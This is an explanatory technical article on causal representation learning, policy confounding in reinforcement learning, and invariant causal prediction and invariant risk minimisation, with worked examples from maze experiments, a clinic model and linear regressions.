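# Causal representation learning and invariant risk minimisation for policies that generalise beyond their training data

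## Histories, representations and causal models

Causal representation learning and invariant risk minimisation are two machine learning approaches to a common problem, in which a system trained on data from some conditions fails under others. The cause is often a spurious correlation, a statistical link that holds in the training data but breaks when something irrelevant to the target changes. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive in sunny California and associates a blue sky with safety. This association becomes a problem when the car drives somewhere cloudier.

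Both approaches draw on causal inference, the study of how to distinguish what causes an outcome from what merely accompanies it. Invariant causal prediction, a statistical procedure from 2016, selects variables whose relation to a target stays the same across several data sets. Invariant risk minimisation, introduced in 2019, has a similar aim but uses learned features. Causal representation learning is more ambitious and tries to recover the causal variables themselves from raw observations such as images. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea of invariance to reinforcement learning, where the learner's own actions affect the data it learns from.

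### Decisions, histories and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring reward, either by trial and error or from records of past behaviour. The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). For a shopkeeper, the state might be today's stock, the action an order to the supplier, and the reward the day's profit. "Markov" means that once s and a are known, earlier events add nothing to the prediction of s′.

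A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Most agents outside games never see the full state. A robot's camera, for example, may not show what is behind the robot. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation at each step, and one observation may not be enough to predict what happens next. The policy then has to use the history, the sequence h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ) of observations and actions so far. A history satisfies the Markov property by construction, so a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are histories.

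That MDP is hard to learn from because it is so large. With ten possible observations and four actions, the number of histories grows fortyfold at every step, or about 100 millionfold over five steps. Almost no history recurs, so the agent can't apply what it learns from one history to another unless it treats the two as alike. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging State and History Representations* that reinforcement learning algorithms are often brittle and use data inefficiently in such settings. The usual remedy is an encoder φ, often a recurrent neural network, that compresses the history h into a short vector φ(h), which the policy uses to choose actions.

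### What a compressed history has to keep

An encoder that throws away the wrong thing can make the best policy impossible to express. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, give a precise condition for a safe compression. A representation φ is Markov if, for every history h and every action a,

- R(h, a) = R(φ(h), a), so the representation suffices to predict the reward;
- P(φ(h′) | h, a) = P(φ(h′) | φ(h), a), so it suffices to predict its own next value.

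A robot that has to leave every room dark must keep track of whether the light is on, but it can forget which door it came in by. Together with the action, the representation φ(h) must predict both the reward and its own next value. An encoder that outputs the same constant for every history predicts its own next value perfectly but is useless, as Ni and colleagues point out. The reward condition rules it out unless the reward depends only on the action. When both conditions hold, any policy that acts on φ(h) has the same expected return in the compressed process as in the original.

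The word "every" matters because a robot that always switches the light on when it enters could drop the light from its memory and still predict perfectly along its usual path. Correlations that the agent's own policy creates, like the one between entering and the light being on, are called policy confounding.

The same idea has older names. In bisimulation, two states are called bisimilar if each action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper are bisimilar for a robot washing dishes. A "model-irrelevance abstraction" is an encoder that merges only bisimilar states, and the "information state" of control theory extends the notion to histories. Ni and colleagues show that many apparently different algorithms are all meant to learn this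 kind of representation.

They also place Markov representations between a weaker kind and a stronger kind. The weaker kind keeps only what is needed to work out the value of each action under the best policy. The stronger kind also predicts the next observation in full. If the dishwashing robot's kitchen has a television, an encoder of the stronger kind has to predict what the television shows, while a Markov representation can ignore it. An observation-predicting representation is always Markov if it also meets the reward condition and its encoder updates step by step. Every Markov representation supports the best policy, but the converses of both statements are false.

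*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) still uses this idea. It trains a recurrent encoder of histories on an objective with one term for each of the two conditions. The dynamics term is highest when the compressed state predicts the next one as well as the full history does.

Learned encoders meet the conditions only approximately. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues study, the resulting error in a policy's value is at most (J_R + γLJ_D)/(1 − γ), where J_R is the worst error in predicted reward, J_D is the worst error in predicted transitions, and L is a constant for how sharply values vary across the representation. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can therefore grow into a value error of 1, even with perfect transitions. J_R and J_D cover all observations and actions, but training measures average error only on those the agent encountered,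 so a small training loss does not guarantee a small bound.

### Structural causal models

Everything so far concerns prediction, but describing causes requires a model that also covers what happens when somebody intervenes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the standard one, the structural causal model. It consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable, called its mechanism, that computes the variable's value from other variables. A mechanism's inputs are the parents, or direct causes, of the variable it computes. A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on.

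Their running example is a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, whose patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment 0 to patients of 0.8 and over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1, where 0 < Δ < 0.4, so treatment 0 is better. Suppose Δ = 0.1 and an analyst has the treatment records but not the ages. In the records, 37.5 per cent of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do, so treatment 1 looks far better. This is because the physician gave treatment 0 only to the oldest patients.

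Age is a confounder here because it influences both treatment and recovery, creating an association between them that is not the effect of one on the other. An intervention removes this association. The notation do(X = 0) means replacing the physician's rule with the constant 0 and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. The recovery rate is 40 per cent under do(X = 0) and 30 per cent under do(X = 1), which correctly ranks treatment 0 above treatment 1. The basic distinction in the field is between P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y when X is observed to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)), its distribution when X is set to x.

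The direct causes of the reward are not enough in a decision process, because the mechanisms repeat at every time step. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a benchmark in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the return also depends on their future values, and hence on the velocities of the cart and pole. A Markov representation therefore has to include the reward's ancestors across time as well as its parents.

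### Why direct causes predict stably, and when they do not

Causal models matter for generalisation because the conditional distribution of a target given its direct causes can stay the same when the mechanisms behind other variables change. The target's mechanism can be written as Y = f(C, N), where C stands for its direct causes and N for noise, meaning all the influences the model leaves out. If N is independent of C, the probability that Y = y given C = c is the probability that f(c, N) = y. This depends only on f and the distribution of N, so changing the mechanism behind any other variable does not affect it.

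In the clinic, a new prescribing rule changes who gets which treatment, but not the chance that a patient of a given age recovers on a given treatment. Variables that are effects of recovery may not have such a stable relation to it. Suppose one clinic sends a discharge letter to all patients who recover and to nobody else, while another sends the letter to everyone. The letter predicts recovery perfectly in the first clinic but doesn't help predict it in the second, although the biology is the same in both. A model trained in the ordinary way on data from the first clinic would use the letter. Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation therefore compare several clinics and avoid relying on any predictor whose relation to recovery shifts between them.

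The argument fails if the target's own mechanism changes. For example, a manufacturer may alter the drug, or an influence hidden in N may become more common, and then the old conditional distribution no longer holds.

It also fails if a hidden cause of the target is associated with the visible ones. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a shop whose stock, order and profit each take the value 0 or 1. A hidden operating factor, present on 90 per cent of days, affects both the manager's order and the profit. When the shelf is empty and the manager orders nothing, the expected profit is 0.1. If an automated system orders nothing on an empty shelf regardless of the hidden factor, the expected profit is 0.82. The profit mechanism and the visible causes are the same in both cases, but the manager orders nothing only when the factor is absent, which is when ordering nothing yields little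 profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's policy earns a total of 1, and a policy that sets the order equal to the stock earns 8.2.

However, the figure of 0.82 stays the same across policies that depend only on the stock. An agent that gathers its own data and acts only on what it records therefore avoids this form of confounding, while a learner that uses someone else's records may not. The agent can still reintroduce the problem when it compresses its records. If an earlier action depended on information that the representation has since dropped, that information now acts as the hidden cause.

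These conditions make some of the literature's claims look too strong. da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that a policy resting only on causal predictors is "inherently robust" to distribution shifts, but it is robust only to shifts that leave the relevant mechanisms unchanged and involve no hidden common cause. Coverage is also a problem. No patient under 0.8 in the clinic ever receives treatment 0, so even an analyst with every patient's age could not learn from the records how young patients respond to it, although that mechanism is invariant.

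### What can change, and two meanings of "environment"

It follows that "generalising" means little until one says which mechanism changes.

The mildest change, in principle, is one that affects only the observations. For example, a camera moves or the kitchen gets new wallpaper, while the underlying states, dynamics and rewards stay fixed. A family of such tasks is a block MDP if each observation also reveals the hidden state. In a block MDP, an encoder that recovers the hidden state solves the problem completely, because the old policy remains correct.

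If the dynamics change, for example because a robot's arm carries a heavier load, the old policy may be wrong even if the encoder is perfect. New rewards can also make the encoder inadequate, because it may have discarded information that the new task requires, such as the appearance of the wallpaper when the robot has to redecorate a room.

With new trajectories, the task stays the same, but the agent lands in a situation that was always possible and that its own policy rarely reached. Suau and colleagues compare this with a person who, out of habit, flips the switch on leaving a room when the lights are already off. They call coping with such situations out-of-trajectory generalisation. Experimenters often have to alter the dynamics to push an agent off its usual path, so this case is easy to confuse with new dynamics. The difference is that the resulting trajectory could have occurred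 in the original task.

The word "environment" also causes confusion. In reinforcement learning it usually means the whole world outside the agent, in effect the MDP. In work on invariance it means one condition under which data arose, such as one hospital or one camera position, and different environments correspond to different interventions on the mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues use both senses at once, since each of their environments is both an experimental condition and an MDP. Using *task* for the decision process in which the agent acts and *environment* for a condition of data collection avoids the confusion. If the task is washing dishes, for example, three kitchens with different wallpaper are three environments.

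### Three meanings of "causal state"

The term "causal state" is especially easy to misread in this literature, because its original meaning has little to do with intervention. It comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies structure in random processes. There, a causal state is a class of histories that all give the same probabilities for the future (Crutchfield, 2017, *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*). Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that these classes are the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. They wrote that causality enters "only in an extremely weak sense", namely that one kind of event regularly follows another. Physicists still use the term this way, for instance in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026).

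Causal states defined by prediction need not identify causes. For example, histories with a falling barometer needle and histories with a steady one predict different weather, so they can belong to different causal states, but pushing the needle up by hand does not affect the storm. A variable is causal in the interventional sense if setting it would change the outcome, as setting the air pressure would.

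In reinforcement learning, the phrase can also mean a Markov representation. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, connect all three meanings. They start from the physicists' definition and prove that histories in the same causal state are bisimilar. The converse does not always hold. For the dishwashing robot, two histories that differ only in what is on the kitchen television are bisimilar but predict different observations. Ni and colleagues therefore class this method with the stronger representations, which predict observations.

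Identifying actual causes requires the further assumption that each action randomly disturbs some of the underlying variables, and that the actions seen in training together disturb every variable that could later change. For example, an agent that can tap a barometer may discover that moving the needle does not change the weather, but an agent that only observes has no data from such interventions, however well its causal states predict.

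## Maze experiments on correlations created by the agent's own policy

Suau and colleagues built three small mazes to show how an agent's own policy can create spurious correlations even in a single task that never changes. They first posted the work in 2023, and it won an award for scientific understanding at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, where a green or purple signal indicates which of two coloured goals the agent should head for. The reward is +1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. It can remember past observations, so it has all the information it needs to solve the task.

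An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal until the end, but a trained agent may not. Suppose it always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and the two paths never overlap. Its location then reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still choose the right goal every time.

To find out whether agents learn this habit, Suau and colleagues trained them in the maze and then tested them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa. The agent could have walked the same route in the original maze, so this is a test of out-of-trajectory generalisation. The agents did much worse in the maze with ice. Once the ice had moved them off their usual path, they could no longer tell which goal was correct.

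Suau and colleagues also tested directly whether the agents had stopped using the signal, because a bad score on the ice doesn't prove that they had. They swapped only the signal's colour in the policy network's input, which consists of the last ten observations, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap made a large difference in the top right of the maze, just before the goal. After 100,000 steps, it made almost none there, and the signal mattered only at the starting cell.

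The direct route takes about eight steps, so the signal was still in the network's input when the agent chose a goal. The network's output had depended on the signal earlier in training but no longer did, so the agents had learned the more robust behaviour first and lost it later.

### Policy confounding defined

Suau and colleagues define a weaker version of the Markov condition that applies only along the agent's usual paths. A representation φ is π-Markov if, for every history h that occurs under the policy π and every action a that π might then take,

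- R(h, a) = R^π(φ(h), a);
- P(φ(h′) | h, a) = P^π(φ(h′) | φ(h), a).

The superscript π means that the right-hand sides take into account only the histories that π produces.

In their framework, φ keeps some of the variables in the history and drops the others. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any further variable would make it non-Markov. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the current location. Under the optimal policy described above, the location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards.

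Policy confounding is the gap between what holds along the policy's own paths and what holds in general. Formally, π confounds φ if at least one of these is true for some history and action:

- R^π(φ(h), a) ≠ R^π(do(φ(h)), a);
- P^π(φ(h′) | φ(h), a) ≠ P^π(φ(h′) | do(φ(h)), a).

Here do(φ(h)) means fixing the variables that φ keeps and considering every possible history that agrees with them, including histories that π never produces. For example, the reward at the green goal is always +1 when the optimal policy brings the agent there, but if someone put the agent there by hand, the reward would be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

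This is ordinary confounding. The signal influences the agent's first move, and therefore its later locations, and also determines which goal gives the reward. When the representation drops the signal, it becomes a hidden common cause of location and reward, much like the patients' age in the clinic example.

The main theorem is that π confounds a representation φ if φ is π-Markov but keeps only some of the variables in a minimal representation. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that π does not confound φ. Then all histories with the same value of φ must give the same reward and the same probabilities of the next value of φ for each action, whether or not π ever visits them. These are the two conditions for being Markov, so φ would be a Markov representation with fewer variables than a minimal one, which is impossible.

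The proof is short because, by definition, a representation that π does not confound is a Markov representation. The theorem shows that whenever an agent can drop a variable it needs and still predict perfectly, this is because its policy visits only some of the possible histories. The theorem does not establish that a neural network trained on those histories will actually drop the variable, so the experiments are needed to test this.

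The definition of policy confounding also covers cases where nothing the agent sees is correlated with anything else. For example, an agent that always stays put receives the same reward for ever, so the empty representation is π-Markov for it and, by the theorem, this is policy confounding. The problem in such cases is better described as missing data.

A representation that works under one policy can also include variables that are useless in general. Suau and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in the same cell and makes the same moves in every episode. This agent can work out where it is from a clock, so the clock alone is a π-Markov representation, but it doesn't help an agent that moves at random. They cite earlier studies in which some video game agents learned to rely on the game timer or on clouds in the background. In fully deterministic Atari games, an agent can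 get a high score by repeating a memorised sequence of actions without using the screen.

### Three mazes and two learning algorithms

The other two mazes test variations on the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other end. It sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has passed the key. During training, it always starts near the key and always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts just short of the door without the key.

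The Diversion maze needs no memory, since the agent sees both its row and its column. The best route stays in the top row, so a trained agent can ignore the part of the observation that shows the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. This is more an example of missing data than of correlated variables, because the row never changes along the best route.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN), and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data gathered by the current policy. DQN, which is off-policy, stores past experiences in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them, so its training data come from a mixture of older and newer policies.

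In all three mazes, PPO's score in the altered version first rose along with its score in the original, then fell once the agent had settled on a particular route. DQN did equally well in both versions, even long after it had found the best policy.

In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN generalised well with a replay buffer of 100,000 experiences but got worse on the ice with a buffer of 10,000. The agent stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the smaller buffer contained nothing from the exploration phase. The larger buffer probably never discarded anything, because the training runs appear to have lasted about 100,000 steps. Keeping all past data is rarely possible in longer training, and Suau and colleagues suggest future work on better ways to choose which experiences to keep.

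### When noise helps and when it does not

The other remedy they tried was adding noise to the agent's actions. The DQN agent with the small buffer continued to take a random action 10 per cent of the time. For PPO, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 20 per cent of the time. Both changes prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze, and noise also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

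The layout of the corridor probably explains the exception. In a later version of Key2Door, the agent can move left or right. It starts at location 2 and has to go left for the key before going right to the door, which is next to location 6. If 20 per cent of its actions are random, half of those are correct by chance, so a well-trained agent makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. To go straight from the start to location 6 without the key, it has to make four mistakes in a row, which happens about once in 10,000 episodes. The agent therefore gets almost no data on the situation it faces in the test, although the same amount of noise can be plenty in another task.

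A designer can't add unlimited noise, because too much changes which policy is best. For example, a route along the edge of a cliff is no longer a good choice if the agent often stumbles. Exploration can also be dangerous outside a simulator.

None of these remedies uses causal inference. Suau and colleagues suggest it for future work, citing research on block MDPs, causal curiosity, deconfounding and invariant policy learning, but tested none of these approaches. It isn't obvious how well invariance-based methods would suit the problem, because they need data from several environments, and an agent that has settled on one policy in one task provides data from only one. Data from its earlier policies might serve as additional environments, since the link between location and signal was weaker then.

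### The advantage function as a remedy

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that a common ingredient of reinforcement learning already reduces policy confounding. The argument concerns policy gradient methods, a family that includes PPO. After an agent takes action a in state s, these methods change the parameters θ of the policy in proportion to

∇ log π(a | s) × w(s, a),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ and points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The weight w determines how far to go in that direction, and a negative weight makes the action less likely.

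One possible weight is the action value Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Most methods instead use the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation. Since the estimate of that average depends on a representation φ, Suau writes the advantage as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(φ(s)).

The term V(φ(s)) is an average of Q over all the states that look the same under φ and all the actions the agent might take in them, weighted by how often each pair occurs. Let p be the probability of the particular pair (s, a) given φ(s), and let Q̃ be the average value of all the other pairs. Then

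V(φ(s)) = pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃.

Substituting this into the definition of the advantage gives Suau's theorem:

A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃).

So the advantage is the difference between this pair and the alternatives, multiplied by the probability that one of the alternatives occurs. If a pair makes up 99 per cent of what the agent experiences in a situation, its advantage is only 1 per cent of that difference, while a rare pair's advantage is almost the full difference.

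Suau illustrates this with the later version of Key2Door, in which the observation also shows whether the agent has the key. Reaching the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. The table shows what happens at location 6 as the policy becomes more reliable, assuming that φ keeps only the location.

| Probability of taking the best action | Probability of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
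|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The action value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. An agent trained on action values therefore gets a full-strength update each time it moves right with the key, but no correction when it moves right without the key, because the weight is 0. The same network handles both situations, so the frequent successes can also make the agent more likely to move right without the key.

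With the advantage, the update for the common, successful move shrinks from 0.305 to 0.006, while the penalty for the rare mistake grows from −0.695 to −0.994. Training therefore reinforces a habit based on location less and corrects it strongly when it fails.

The factor 1 − p only partly explains the first change. For moving right with the key, this factor falls from about 0.58 in the first row to about 0.10 in the last. Q − Q̃ also falls, from about 0.52 to 0.06, because a better policy recovers quickly after moving left by mistake. Suau's explanation emphasises how common each pair is, but in this example the rising value of the alternatives matters slightly more.

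Subtracting V doesn't change the average update over unlimited data, but it matters in practice because training uses small batches, of 32 samples in these PPO experiments. A batch may well contain many visits to location 6 with the key and none without it. In such a batch, updates based on action values push the policy strongly towards moving right, whereas updates based on the advantage hardly push it at all.

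### Why PPO failed in the earlier experiments

PPO normally uses the advantage, yet it failed in all three mazes in the original study. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which undoes the scaling.

The last row of the table shows how large the effect can be. At location 6 with the key, moving right has an advantage of 0.006 and moving left has one of −0.044. In a batch where the agent always has the key and moves right nine times out of ten, the advantages average 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Normalisation turns 0.006 into about 0.33, slightly more than the advantage of the same move under the random policy in the first row, so the habit keeps getting strong reinforcement after it should have faded.

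Suau tested this by training PPO with and without normalisation. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalised advantages did badly when they started near the door without the key, as the explanation predicts. This is good evidence that normalisation can cause the problem, but weaker evidence that it caused the earlier failure, because the later experiments also changed the step penalty, the learning rate and what the agent could see in Key2Door.

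The main comparison used PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, again with 10 seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three mazes, while those trained on action values did well only in the originals. Larger batches helped the action-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

Suau also repeated the test of swapping one input and measuring the change in the policy. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze, while those trained on action values ignored it after the first step. But the agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, while the others settled on one route for each colour. The benefit may therefore come partly from more varied experience and not only from reweighting each sample.

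The theorem assumes that Q reflects the full state, which is reasonable if the estimate comes at least partly from the returns the agent received. If a neural network also estimates Q from the reduced representation, the formula no longer holds in this form. The analysis also assumes a finite set of states and actions.

Suau's mazes were "specifically designed to expose the phenomenon", and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks. Suau also offers no guarantee that training on advantages leads to a causal representation, meaning a Markov one. In *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2022), Pan and colleagues had already interpreted the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return.

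### Evidence from larger tasks

Larger tasks provide related but less direct evidence. The most striking results come from Lan, Zhang and Hsieh's *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). They trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, then had each agent take over partway through another agent's run. They selected the takeover points from successful runs, so recovery was possible. An agent failed if the robot fell or the simulator otherwise ended the run early.

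The table shows failure rates when both agents had learned with the same algorithm. The first figure in each cell is for agents that continued from their own states, and the second is for agents that took over from other agents. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) are off-policy algorithms.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
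| Walker2d | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

PPO did worst on three of the four robots, which fits the maze results. But SAC and TD3 also failed often, even though they learn from a replay buffer, so off-policy learning alone is evidently not enough in these tasks.

Suau and colleagues interpret these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents come to rely on features of their own usual postures. Lan and colleagues did not test this possibility. Each agent held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped. An agent that took over from another might fall because its network had learned to ignore something important, or because it had never practised recovering from the other agent's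 posture. The Ant results suggest that task difficulty also matters. The Ant robot has four legs and rarely falls, so agents could take over from one another without much trouble. An experiment like the signal swap in the T-Maze would help to distinguish these explanations.

Lan and colleagues found a remedy, which was to start some of the SAC agents' training episodes from states in the agents' own earlier runs. They chose states where an agent had once done well but now expected a low return. In the humanoid task, the failure rate after taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, with no loss of ordinary performance. Picking the old states at random only lowered it to 19.7 per cent. The method requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, so it would be difficult to use on a physical robot.

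A similar problem affects agents that plan with a learned model of their task, such as MuZero. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalised poorly to policies it was not trained on, which limited how much planning could improve the policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions to which its current policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. Suau cites the poor generalisation as evidence of policy confounding, but the model could also be inaccurate simply because it had little data from other policies.

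The experiment closest to the mazes is in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024). An agent had to reach the centre of a cross from one of its four ends. Each starting point had its own background colour, so on the optimal paths the colour alone determined the right move. The correlation disappeared if the agent also visited the other ends under each colour. A PPO agent solved all four training cases but failed when the background was white. As in the T-Maze, the correlation came from the agent's policy, but the test used a new background instead of a new route through the same task.

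The proposed remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of exploration of random length. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up and learns only from that second part. In the cross experiment, which used 100 seeds, agents trained this way coped with the new colour. The method also improved performance on unseen versions of larger tasks, including a partially observed 3D maze in the game engine ViZDoom, where the agent had to rely on memory. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reported mixed results on Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games.

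Weltevrede and colleagues also found that more exploration can worsen generalisation. In a small world of four connected rooms, agents that explored continuously saw more of the possible states and actions than agents trained with Explore-Go, but did worse on new layouts. The agents that explored continuously estimated the value of each action less accurately, probably because they often tried actions without following them up. Varied experience can therefore weaken one spurious correlation but introduce others if the agent learns the wrong action values from that experience.

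*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools can learn spurious associations between particular cues and particular tools. This problem is related, but the study did not test whether the agents' own policies had created the associations. Similarly, in work on goal misgeneralisation, experimenters usually build the misleading correlation into the training task themselves.

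## How invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation work

The trained T-Maze agent's own data doesn't show that the match between location and signal depends on the agent's habits. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) look for this kind of dependence by comparing environments. Both methods were developed for problems where a model predicts a target from some inputs and takes no actions.

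### An effect that is a good predictor

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the problem with an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance v;
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance v;
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and v differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues set it to 10 and 20, but the values 1 and 4 make the effect easier to see. With unlimited data, least-squares regression gives these weights:

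| Variables used | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

The weights in the last row are 1/(v + 1) on X₁ and v/(v + 1) on X₂. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance v, and X₂ by noise of variance 1. The regression puts more weight on whichever is closer to Y, so weight shifts from X₁ to X₂ as v grows.

X₂ is very useful for predicting Y as long as nothing interferes with it. At v = 4, the mean squared error is 4 with X₁ alone and 0.8 with both variables. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, therefore puts a weight of 0.71 on X₂ and only 0.29 on X₁ when the two environments contribute equal amounts of data. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, Y doesn't change, but the ERM prediction jumps to about 714,000. The regression on X₁ alone is unaffected.

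Minimising the loss in the worst environment instead of the average loss doesn't work here. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, so the model still uses X₂. Looking for features that have the same distribution everywhere doesn't work either, because it would rule out X₁, whose variance changes.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a statistics journal in 2016, use the stability of direct causes in reverse. ICP looks for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same in every environment:

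1. Take every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty set, and test whether the target depends on it in the same way in all environments. In the linear version, this means the same regression weights and the same distribution of errors.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5 per cent.
3. Return the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

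A quick version of the test fits one regression to all the data, then checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

The third step is needed because an accepted subset can contain variables that are not causes. Suppose that only the variance of X₁ changes in the example, from 1 to 4, while the noise in Y keeps a variance of 1. The four subsets then fare as follows:

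- The empty set fails, because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5.
- X₂ alone fails, because its weight rises from 0.67 to 0.83.
- X₁ alone passes, with a weight of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both environments.
- X₁ and X₂ together pass, with weights of 0.5 each and an error variance of 0.5 in both environments.

ICP returns X₁, the only variable in both accepted subsets. The subset {X₁, X₂} is accepted because the mechanisms of Y and X₂ are the same in the two environments, so the data contain no evidence that X₂ is unreliable.

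Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

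ICP comes with a guarantee. If S* is the set of direct causes and Ŝ is the set that ICP returns, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

At α = 5 per cent, the chance that ICP's output contains any variable that is not a direct cause of Y is at most 5 per cent. The relation between Y and its set of direct causes, S*, is the same in all environments, so the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α. ICP outputs only the variables common to all accepted subsets, so whenever the test accepts S*, every variable in the output belongs to S*. This holds even if the tests on all other subsets give the wrong answer, so ICP needs no correction for the number of tests. But the guarantee covers only false inclusions, and ICP can miss any number of direct causes.

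The guarantee requires the same two conditions as stable prediction from direct causes: the target's mechanism, including its noise, must not change, and the target and its direct causes must have no hidden common cause. Peters and colleagues extend the method to some cases with hidden variables, but the tests become much harder to compute.

The way an analyst divides the data into environments must not depend on the target or on anything the target influences. For example, if the target is recovery, a hospital could split its patients by year of admission but not by length of stay, since recovery affects how long they stay. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments, so ICP can be used on data from uncontrolled changes as well as from planned experiments.

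### Cost and empty answers

With p candidate variables, there are 2ᵖ subsets to test, which is 1,024 for 10 variables, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. One way to reduce the number of tests is to assume that there are at most a few direct causes and test only small subsets. Another is to run an ordinary regression first and keep only the variables that help to predict the target. If this screening keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

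ICP often returns the empty set. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes the test and the output is empty. The same can happen if the environments hardly differ or there is too little data to detect the differences. The output is also empty if two accepted subsets have no variable in common, which can happen when two variables carry nearly the same information.

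Even strong interventions can fail to reveal a cause if their effects cancel out. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise. One experiment holds A at 0 and another holds B at 0. If the noise in A has the same distribution as the noise in B, then Y has the same distribution in both experiments and in the undisturbed data. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, although A and B are both direct causes of Y.

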